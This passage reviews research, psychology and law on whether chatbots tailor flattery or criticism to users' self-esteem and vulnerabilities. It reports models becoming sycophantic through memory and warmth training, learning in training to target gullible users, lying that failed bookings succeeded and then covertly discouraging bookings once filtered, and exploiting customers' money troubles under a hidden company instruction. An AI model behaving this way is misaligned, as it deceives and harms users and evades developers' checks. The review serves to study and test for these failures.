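Jain and colleagues also tested whether the students' conversations made models more sycophantic. They took ten conflicts from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and rewrote them so that any student might have asked about them. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Models answered with no background information, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from those conversations.

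The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without any background, and how many percentage points each kind of background added.

| | No background | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
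| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Some of these increases had little to do with the students. Unrelated conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For the first two models, the students' own conversations added about as much. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

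The increases also weren't clearly tailored to individual students. Sycophancy in personal advice didn't depend significantly on the student's gender or politics, or on how well the model had understood their personality. With 38 students, the study could have detected only large differences. Still, its results look more like models becoming more agreeable to everyone than like models adjusting their flattery to each person.

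The study found better evidence of tailoring when models explained political issues. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the model their past conversations made no difference on average, but explanations matched better when the model had guessed the student's politics accurately. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 mini when the model guessed very accurately than when it made no guess. The analysis didn't test whether the same students also gave higher ratings to explanations written without their conversations, so some of this pattern could have come from students who rate everything generously.

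### Tests of memory

Newer tests have examined memory in more detail, mostly with invented users. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models factual questions along with memories that pointed to a wrong answer. A user might have said that their school taught them the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The table shows how often models followed the user's memory and answered incorrectly.

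| | No memory | Whole conversation history | Seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 27% | 45% | 44% to 65% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 19% | 33% | 32% to 43% |

Most of the memory systems, which save and retrieve selected details, did more harm than the full history. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found the same pattern and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from a conversation. This may be because extraction removes context. For example, "I sometimes worry that I'm a bad writer" could become "is a bad writer", which the model later treats as a fact.

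Asking the models "Are you sure?" generally made their answers worse. Warning the models to use memories only when appropriate helped when memories conflicted with evidence, but made them worse at using relevant memories.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses self-views more directly. Some of its questions invite a model to affirm how the user sees themselves, while others concern the user's opinions or claimed expertise. Across 18 models, the average failure rate was 94.9% for self-conceptions, 92.4% for opinions and 92.0% for expertise. GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall failure rate on the sycophancy questions, at 59%, and three models failed all of them.

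These figures are weak evidence of how often memory causes sycophancy in everyday use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic. Switching off the memories reduced failures substantially, so memory contributed. But the published averages don't separate flattering self-conceptions from negative ones, and a model may confirm "I'm a natural leader" more readily than "I'm a natural failure."

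### Warm models and sad users

A user's mood can also affect how a model responds. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, and trained five models on them. They asked these models and the originals questions with known answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

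The warm models gave wrong answers more often. The table shows how many percentage points their error rates exceeded those of the original models.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors from warm models |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 6.8 |
| **Admiration or deference towards the model** | 5.2 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
| **A wrong answer they believed** | 11.0 |
| **An emotion and a wrong answer** | 12.1 |

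Warmth seems to cause the extra errors, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on most general tests of ability, and two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did not become less reliable overall. Telling models to be warm also led to more errors, though less consistently than training them to be warm.

The users' mistaken beliefs in this study were about facts, such as the capital of France, so the study doesn't show whether a warm model would also agree with self-criticism, which is probably more common among people who are sad. Training for warmth could make a model more likely to contradict self-criticism, because the friendly response to "I'm a failure" is usually to disagree, while the friendly response to a factual claim is usually to agree.

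### Training that finds the most exploitable users

Memory and warmth change how a model treats users without any reward for treating them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such a reward exists in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other AI models. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on these, and repeated the process several times.

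In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the behaviour. Their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. After training, one model told a pharmacist that her plan to sell medication from work to pay for gambling was "a clever one".

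In another test, the model learned to target users without being told who was gullible. Half the users were gameable, and the notes about users differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red and not people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. This kind of training can use any clue that correlates with ratings. If people who doubt their own writing rated replies differently, a habit of opening with "this is probably rubbish, but" might be enough for a model to single them out.

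When users' opening messages gave no clue to their type, the model had to learn it during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users, so some users received treatment suited to the other type.

A model that serves everyone needs strong clues to adapt to a rare kind of user. Suppose encouraging a gameable user raises the rating by as much as encouraging any other user lowers it. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else (0.98 / 0.02 = 49) to meet that condition. The background notes in the experiment were that informative. People who prefer criticism to praise may also be rare, so a passing remark would probably not identify them, but a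 saved memory might.

### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training, but even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, so they looked safer than they were.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where a chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

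Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the targeting. The model that had learned to exploit 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training. An average over typical users reveals little about behaviour that only a few users see. A developer looking for tailored flattery or criticism would have to test a model with many different kinds of user and compare the results.

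### Simulated users and real ones

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find exploitable users if they exist, but the researchers created those users by instructing some simulated users to reward harmful replies. They argue that at least a small minority of real people would give similar ratings, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The users in the therapy setting also wanted approval for what they were doing, so the model learned to endorse their conduct. The experiment didn't test whether it could learn to disparage people who preferred criticism.

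Williams and colleagues cite a related 2024 study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right. But paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, while ordinary users reveal much more, so training on raters' feedback can only teach models tricks that work on raters in general.

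Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that models can use personal information against people without any special training. They had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model wouldn't otherwise have recommended. In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it didn't have the instruction, but when it did, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

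Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, although ChatGPT users on Reddit had named isolated people among those most vulnerable to its validation. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced slightly less of this pressure than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the instruction.

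These models were following a company's instruction, so the study doesn't show that they would learn to do this from customers' ratings. But it suggests that a model can already exploit a weakness that someone mentions, and would only have to learn when doing so is rewarded.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case involving real users' ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people and validating their doubts. It resembles the simulations in that users' ratings appear to have rewarded replies that weren't good for those users.

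ChatGPT's behavior isn't evidence that the model had learned what each user liked. OpenAI used the ratings to train one model for everyone, so whatever the model learned from them came from users as a group. A shared model can still learn to treat different kinds of people differently, as the simulations show, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test for this. Differences between users could also have come from ChatGPT's memory feature. Or the model may have been equally agreeable with everyone and validated doubts when users expressed them.

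### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt that tailoring makes much difference. Jiang and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages tailored to their readers did little better than generic ones. If a good general argument persuades almost everybody, generic flattery might also work as well as tailored flattery, and a company may gain little by working out who is reading.

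However, Jiang and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalized messages outperformed generic ones. The benefit of tailoring probably depends on the subject and on which facts about a person the model has.

Self-views probably matter more for flattery than personal details do for political arguments, because how people see themselves directly affects whether they believe a compliment. A reader's age doesn't change the case for a tax cut, though it may affect how appealing the reader finds it.

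Preference learning also rewards responses that people like rather than responses that persuade them, and people can like a compliment they don't believe. Tailoring could therefore improve a model's ratings without making it more persuasive, or the reverse. The persuasion results are a reason not to assume that tailored flattery would be powerful, but they can't show whether a model would learn it.

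### Criticism for people who prefer it

None of the studies described here shows a deployed model criticising particular users because those users prefer criticism. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people could choose between three AIs, and some picked the one that challenged their views. But that AI challenged everyone who tried it because the researchers had instructed it to, not because it had adapted to individual users.

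Naveed and Fain's model comes closer, since it gave harsher feedback on work that users said they disliked. But it was responding to what they had just said, as it might with any user, and hadn't learned from their earlier choices that they liked criticism.

A developer could test for that kind of learning by submitting the same essay, with no comment on its quality, from the accounts of people who had often chosen critical replies and people who had often chosen praise. If the first group got harsher feedback, the developer could repeat the test with their past choices removed from the system to see whether those choices were the cause.

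## Can feedback be fitted to a person's self-esteem without exploiting it?

Good teachers and therapists fit their feedback to the person, so a chatbot does nothing wrong just by adapting to a user's self-esteem. A writing teacher might start with the best paragraph when a student is close to giving up, and with the worst when a student thinks the essay is finished. Both students can still learn how good their essays are. A promising safeguard is for chatbots to vary their tone between users but not their judgment of the work, though this rule has gaps. The studies on how to praise people with low self-esteem did not involve AI, so applying their findings to chatbots is an inference.

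### Helping people accept a compliment

People with low self-esteem often doubt praise that doesn't match their self-view, and more direct praise can make things worse. *More Than Words* (Marigold, Holmes and Ross, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which people with low self-esteem felt less secure in their relationships after researchers told them they were very considerate.

Marigold and colleagues tried a less direct approach. Students in relationships recalled a compliment from their partner. Some then had to explain why their partner admired them, and what the compliment meant to them and to the relationship. Others described details such as where they were and what they were wearing, or got no special instructions. In a later experiment, some students had to consider *whether* the compliment showed admiration and *whether* it was meaningful.

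The table shows how secure students with low self-esteem felt in their relationships, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Straight away | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment (119 students): no instructions** | 5.24 | 5.49 |
| **Described the details** | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| **Explained the admiration** | 6.23 | 6.34 |
| **Third experiment (90 students): no instructions** | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| **Considered whether it showed admiration** | 5.33 | 5.64 |
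| **Explained the admiration** | 6.03 | 6.26 |

Explaining the admiration made students with low self-esteem feel about as secure as those with high self-esteem. When the instruction was turned into a question, the gain was only about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Marigold and colleagues think the exercise works because it takes the compliment's importance for granted, so people don't stop to ask whether they deserve it.

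The first experiment, with 53 students, had weaker results. The researchers also excluded Asian students from the analysis after noticing their lower self-esteem scores, and say the results were weaker with them included. But *Overcoming acceptance insensitivity* (Marigold, 2008) found that the benefits also showed up two weeks later in partners' reports of how participants treated them, which makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

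In the 2017 study by Kille and colleagues, concrete thinking helped people with low self-esteem enjoy compliments, which seems to conflict with Marigold's findings. Ashokkumar and Swann add that thinking about a compliment abstractly could do harm. They suggest that participants in the two studies were thinking abstractly about different things. Someone who considers what it means to be "thoughtful" will compare the word with what she believes about herself, but someone who explains why her partner admires her starts by assuming that he does. This is plausible but doesn't explain why describing the details didn't help Marigold's students.

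If Kille's result carries over to chatbots, a writer with low self-esteem should find "your second paragraph answers the obvious objection" easier to accept than "you're a gifted writer".

### Explaining one's own success

In *Directed Abstraction*, Zunick, Fazio and Vasey (2015) adapted Marigold's exercise to people's own successes. One group completed a sentence such as "I was able to achieve a successful performance because I am…", while a control group described how they had done the task.

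In the first experiment, 86 students judged whether the number of dots on a screen was above or below a target. The researchers told all of them that they had scored in the 92nd percentile for "Intuitive Perception and Estimation Ability", an ability they had made up. To make the score convincing, the researchers left a sheet on each desk with four lower scores in different handwriting. Among students who doubted their general competence, explaining the "success" raised a combined score for belief in this ability and expectations of future success by 0.73 standard deviations. It made no reliable difference to the more confident students.

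The next two experiments used real speeches. In the first, 172 people recalled a speech that had gone reasonably well, and the exercise raised similar scores by 0.26 standard deviations among the self-doubters. In the second, 59 students with a fear of public speaking had just given two speeches and watched them on video, and the difference was 0.53 standard deviations. In the last experiment, 64 students did well on some anagrams and then got a set that was extremely hard or impossible. Of those who had explained their success, 42% chose to try at least one more set, compared with 18% of the control group. The extra sets also contained impossible anagrams, so persisting did these students little good.

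*Abstract “why” Thoughts About Success Lead to Greater Positive Generalization* (2015), an online experiment by a different team with 222 sport participants, also found that people drew broader positive conclusions from a success when they thought about why it had happened.

Zunick and colleagues measured their results within a single session, and a longer test was less encouraging. In *Directed abstraction during initial skill learning promotes performance and lasting self-concept change* (2019), Zunick and Fazio had 72 students learn HTML, the code behind web pages, in three weekly sessions. A month later, the exercise had no overall effect on students' motivation or their opinion of their abilities, and it worked no better for those who had started with a low opinion of their computing skills. It did help students who had progressed slowly at first and believed that intelligence can change.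 But 72 students is a small sample for finding differences between subgroups, so other researchers would need to replicate this result before anyone relied on it.

### Inflated praise

Adults who want to encourage a child with low self-esteem often use stronger words. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That’s Not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 712 adults, mostly parents, what they would say to imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. The researchers counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem and 18% for those with high self-esteem. The researchers then filmed 114 parents doing maths exercises with their children at home. Children with lower self-esteem again got more inflated praise, even after the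 researchers adjusted for how many answers the children got right.

In a study of how praise affects children, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting at a Dutch science museum. A supposed professional painter then sent each child a note that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or didn't comment on it. Afterwards the children chose four times between an easy picture to draw and a difficult one that would teach them more.

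Children with self-esteem more than 1.3 standard deviations below average chose fewer difficult pictures after inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful") than after plain praise ("beautiful"). Those more than 0.5 standard deviations above average chose more. If self-esteem scores follow a bell curve, the first group is about one child in ten and the second about three in ten. The effects were modest. For each standard deviation of lower self-esteem, children chose about 0.26 fewer difficult pictures after inflated praise and 0.29 more after plain praise.

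The children found the inflated praise as sincere as the plain praise, whatever their self-esteem, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the result. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they can't meet again, but they didn't ask the children about this fear. The children also made their choices soon after reading the note, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. *The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) cites related findings in adults but no repeat of the museum experiment.

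Their review also suggests why adults keep inflating praise. Children probably look pleased at first, and any harm comes later, when they struggle with something. Training a chatbot on quick ratings could go wrong in the same way, because a thumbs-up can't show whether the user avoided a difficult writing task the next day.

### Four tests for exploitation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and their accounts suggest different ways to tell whether feedback exploits someone. Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to lead a person's beliefs, desires or emotions astray. On that view, we should ask whether the feedback makes people's view of themselves less accurate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, so we might ask whether users would object if they learned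 that the feedback was fitted to their self-esteem. Others think manipulation works by bypassing a person's judgment. For a commercial chatbot, we can also ask whether fitting the feedback this way increases engagement at the expense of the user's own goals.

The table applies these four tests to three of the cases above and to an invented chatbot. Several of the answers are debatable.

| | Makes self-assessment less accurate? | Would the person object? | Puts engagement over their goals? | Bypasses judgment? |
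|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining a partner's real compliment** | Probably not | Probably not | No | Partly |
| **Explaining a made-up success** | Yes | Perhaps | No | Partly |
| **Inflated praise for a child** | Unclear | Perhaps | No | Unclear |
| **A chatbot that tells a writer his decent essay is bad, because he then comes back more often** | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

Whether feedback bypasses a person's judgment is the least useful test of exploitation here. Marigold's exercise seems to work partly because people don't question the compliment, yet it probably leaves them with a more accurate belief. She and her colleagues cite evidence that people with low self-esteem underestimate how much their partners love them. In the invented chatbot example, the writer does use his judgment, comparing the chatbot's criticism with what he already believes and finding that it fits.

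The philosopher Moti Gorin has argued that people can manipulate others even with good arguments, if they choose the arguments for their effect and not because they are good. Eylon and Heyd make a similar point about the flatterer whose compliment happens to be true. This suggests asking whether a chatbot's feedback on an essay would have changed if the essay had been better. If the chatbot would have called any essay by that writer bad, its criticism is suspect even when the essay deserves it.

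The accuracy test gives more sensible results. It distinguishes explaining a real success from explaining a made-up one, and Zunick and colleagues warn against using their exercise when the success isn't real. But applying the test requires knowing how good the work is, and feedback can also do harm without changing what people believe. In the museum experiment, the change was in what children chose to draw, and a child could judge her drawing accurately and still be afraid to try a harder one.

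Whether people would object to feedback fitted to their self-esteem depends on what they learn about it. A writer who doubts himself might welcome gentler wording but hate to discover a stored note saying that he has low self-esteem. The test of whether people would object is also least reliable for those who most need protection, because someone who feels he deserves criticism might not object to a chatbot that belittles him.

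Inflated praise passes the engagement test, since the adults who give it usually mean well. That seems right, because feedback can be harmful without being exploitative. A chatbot may have no intentions, but its developers choose what to reward. If they rewarded it for return visits and it learned to disparage the writers who respond by coming back, they would be profiting from those writers' self-doubt, even if nobody had planned it. The clearest cases of exploitation therefore fail both the accuracy and engagement tests.

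### The same verdict in a different tone

These tests are hard to apply to every reply, so developers might prefer a simpler rule that lets tone vary between users but requires the same verdict for all of them. This rule would fit the approach Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which lets users adjust a model within limits set by laws and developers' policies.

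Suppose the confident and doubtful writers submit the same essay, which deserves 5 out of 10. The chatbot might tell the confident writer, "I'd give this 5 out of 10. The argument is clear, but two of your three main claims have no evidence, so don't submit it yet." It might tell the doubtful writer, "Your argument is clear, which gives you something to build on. Two of your three main claims don't have evidence yet, so I'd add some before you submit it. At the moment I'd give it 5 out of 10."

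Both writers get the same strength, fault, grade and advice. The rule would stop the chatbot from telling the confident writer that the essay is brilliant, and from agreeing with the doubtful one that it is hopeless. A developer could check this by removing the grades from many such replies and asking readers to guess them. If readers guess higher grades for confident users than for doubtful users with the same essay, the verdict has changed along with the tone.

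The verdict has to include more than the grade. Otherwise, the chatbot could give both writers 5 out of 10 and mention the missing evidence to only one. It could still raise two problems with a discouraged writer and leave the other five for later, as a teacher sensibly might, if it said that there was more to fix.

The rule also has to treat the essay and the writer separately. Under Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula, a schoolchild deserves more praise than a journalist for the same essay. Both can still receive the same grade, as long as the extra praise depends on the writer's actual ability and not on the writer's opinion of that ability.

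A more serious objection is that tone affects what people believe. In Marigold's third experiment, changing an instruction to a question made a large difference, even though both versions used the words "admired" and "significant". Belding, Naufel and Fujita (2015) propose in *Using High-Level Construal and Perceptions of Changeability to Promote Self-Change* that whether people accept criticism depends partly on whether they think they can change. If so, adding the single word "yet" might make criticism easier to accept.

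Different people may also interpret the same feedback differently. Suppose the confident writer and the doubtful writer both deserve a 5, but the confident writer takes every grade to be a point higher than it is, and the doubtful writer takes it to be a point lower. If the chatbot tells both of them 5, they will believe 6 and 4. If it tells the confident writer 4 and the doubtful writer 6, both will believe the truth. But it will have lied to both of them, and they would have good reason to distrust its grades if they ever compared them. It would be better to give both writers a 5 and either show them sample essays that got 4, 5 and 6 or ask them to sum up the feedback in their own words.

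Some users want a blunt verdict, and there is some reason to give them one. *SeER Model of Constructive Feedback* cites a 1989 laboratory study in which negative feedback from a credible source strongly improved people's performance. The rule allows bluntness because bluntness is a matter of tone, but "this is bad" can make a 5 sound like a 3. A user who asks for brutal honesty should therefore get the same grade as everyone else, in plainer words. Users can also ask to have their work judged by a tougher standard, which is a different request. If the doubtful writer asks whether a national magazine would publish his essay, the chatbot can tell him that it is nowhere near good enough, provided it would tell the confident writer the same.

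The rule gives little guidance when there is no work to judge. The user who called herself a failure after missing a deadline hadn't submitted anything for a chatbot to grade. Whether she prefers a gentle or blunt tone, the chatbot could still be accurate about the missed deadline without treating it as evidence about her whole life.

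## What limits do laws and developers place on such tailoring?

Laws in force in December 2026 do little to stop a chatbot from flattering or disparaging an adult unless serious harm is likely. A New York law that bans flattery outright takes effect in January 2027, but it mainly protects children. Developers' published rules go further than the law, though their models don't reliably follow them.

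### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the user is. Another covers the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret both bans (*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur).

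Low self-esteem alone probably doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities. The Commission says the vulnerability must result from belonging to one of the three groups, and the Commission excludes loneliness, which anyone can experience. The same reasoning should exclude low self-esteem, except where it results from belonging to one of those groups, such as when a person is 13.

It is less clear whether depression counts as a disability. The Commission's definition includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, keep someone from participating fully in society. Severe depression that lasts for years could meet this definition, but a month of low mood probably wouldn't. The Commission doesn't discuss depression as a disability, so this is only an interpretation of its definition.

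The ban on manipulation could still protect adults with low self-esteem, because the Commission says it may cover weaknesses that aren't on the list. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the manipulation. The Commission mentions that a system may learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, and preference learning could produce tailored flattery in this way. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company took suitable precautions.

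A regulator would also have to show that the manipulation seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not impaired decision-making.

The chatbot in the earlier example calls a writer's decent essay bad because he then comes back more often. Hurt feelings and wasted evenings probably wouldn't be serious enough harm, but dropping out of university or harming himself might be. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, and accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. But someone with a negative self-view may have been thinking of giving up anyway, so it would be hard to prove that the chatbot's agreement with that view changed his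 decision.

Regulators would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the Commission lets them consider a particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalized. This could matter a lot, since a particular user might believe criticism that an average user would ignore.

A user's preference for criticism wouldn't settle whether the tailoring is lawful. The Commission treats influence as lawful persuasion when people know about it and freely accept it. That may cover someone who asks for blunt feedback, but not someone whose past choices have trained a model to belittle him without his knowledge. The ban can also apply when people recognise the manipulation but can't resist it.

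### American laws on chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if they might reasonably think it is. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. These requirements wouldn't stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user who calls herself a failure but doesn't mention suicide or self-harm.

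Other states have passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Most require operators to take reasonable steps against certain harms to minors, including emotional manipulation and dependency. Most also exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, so the laws may not apply when someone asks a general assistant about an essay.

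A new New York law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars companies from offering twelve features to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. One is output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The Senate's first version, from January 2026, barred flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. It also let injured users sue, which the final law does not.

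The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot calls a 15-year-old's sound essay hopeless because she has always chosen harsh replies. That is sycophancy if the word includes agreeing with a user's self-criticism, but a court might read "flattery or sycophancy" as only pleasing people. The law also bans output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so it might prohibit "I think you're bad at this" but allow "this essay is bad", which could hurt her just as much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, as reported in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

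New York's new restrictions stop applying once a company has confirmed that a user is an adult, so adults have to rely mostly on general consumer law. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The allegations concern a product that was too agreeable in general, not one that treated users differently according to how they saw themselves.

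### What developers promise

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, models should not flatter users or change their position just to agree with them. They should also give constructive criticism when people ask for feedback on their work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise rules out flattery, sycophancy and attempts to make people rely on Claude when this isn't in their interests. It lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Google also promised less flattery when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, but that promise, made in a product announcement, is much less detailed than the other two companies' rules.

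Companies also let people change how a chatbot talks. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose personalities such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Cynical", and separately adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These settings are meant to change the chatbot's manner, but neither they nor the published rules guarantee that two people with different settings will get the same opinion of the same essay.

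Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of these rules, as Naveed and Fain's feedback tests and Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excessive praise showed. A rule against sycophancy gives outsiders something to test, but it isn't evidence of how a model treats a particular user.

### Letting users choose a style

A style setting makes tailoring visible. Someone who has chosen "blunt" knows why the replies are harsh and can switch back, which is much harder if a model has learned the preference from their clicks.

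People's choices may not match what they say they want from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support with a personal problem. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). Yet when other participants tried three AIs, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. All three had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views, so people who seem to be choosing a style may be choosing which opinion to hear.

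A setting would help a writer whose chatbot had wrongly concluded that he liked harsh criticism, but it would do little for one who does prefer to be put down, because he would probably choose the harshest option. A gentle setting might not protect him either, since a chatbot can agree in a warm tone that he has no talent. Settings are safer if they change only the tone and not the chatbot's assessment, but developers would have to check that the assessment stays the same.

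### Changing only the user's profile

Developers can check for such tailoring by giving a model the same essay many times and changing only the information it has about the writer. If the grade changes with the writer's self-esteem, the model is tailoring its verdict. Jain and colleagues used a similar method to show that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic.

These tests are cheap compared with experiments on people. Suppose a model's grades for one essay vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two profiles, a developer needs

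n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63 replies for each profile.

The developer would then repeat the test with other essays and profiles, which a computer can do overnight.

The profiles have to include people's past choices as well as their self-esteem. Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 10. A model might give a self-doubting writer a 6 if he has usually chosen praise and a 4 if he has usually chosen criticism. If the two kinds of writer are equally common, the average grade for self-doubting writers is still 5, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem.

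With the right profiles, this is the most direct way to catch a model that belittles people who like it. But it only catches tailoring that depends on something in the profiles. Williams and colleagues trained a model to pick out exploitable users by their favourite colour, which few testers would think to check. Testers need to compare the comments as well as the grades. When there is no work to grade, they would have to decide what a fair answer looks like before they could tell whether a profile changed it.

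### Limiting what personalization learns from

A developer could also stop a system from learning certain things about its users, for example by ignoring return visits when training a model or by not storing notes about people's self-esteem. There is some evidence that this would help, since switching off memories substantially reduced sycophancy in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. The European Commission also says that collecting less personal data may help prevent personalized manipulation.

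Which signals to remove depends on the problem. If a developer ignored the doubtful writer's considered choices but kept using his quick ratings, which probably favour praise, the model might stop belittling him and start flattering him. Ignoring his return visits would remove the reward for keeping him coming back, but not the reward for replies he likes in the moment.

New York's law has a strict version of this safeguard. For minors and users of unknown age, it bars chatbots from using health information or "matters personal to the user" that they learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A note that a girl thinks she is stupid would almost certainly count as a personal matter. It is less clear whether the law would apply to a reward model trained on her choices, which might have the same effect without containing such a note.

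Limits on stored information would not stop a model from reacting to what someone has just written. A writer who introduces every essay with "this is rubbish" could still get harsher feedback every time. Such limits also have a drawback, because a chatbot that can't store the writer's self-criticism may not store the good mark they got last week either, and that mark might be the best evidence against their low opinion of themselves.

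### The privacy cost of protection

A system has to identify vulnerable users before it can give them special protection, and it could use the same knowledge to exploit them. In *Safer for Whom?*, models gave safer answers to users who disclosed an eating disorder, but most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested exploited customers' distress or money problems when a company's instructions gave them a reason to.

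The Commission's guidelines distinguish between these uses by their purpose. For instance, a bank may consider a customer's age or financial situation to protect and support them, but not to exploit them in ways that cause significant harm. This distinction is sensible but difficult to enforce from outside, because the stored information looks the same in both cases.

The inference will also often be wrong. Suppose one user in ten has a very negative self-view, and a system correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 20% of everyone else. About 69% of the people it flags would be flagged wrongly. The system would have analysed everybody's conversations and recorded a sensitive, mistaken guess about nearly one user in five.

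New York limits the privacy risk of its age checks by requiring companies to delete the information immediately afterwards and not use it for anything else, unless another law requires otherwise. This works for age because a company can check it once and keep only the result. It wouldn't work as well for self-esteem, which a system would have to keep monitoring because it varies by subject and over time.

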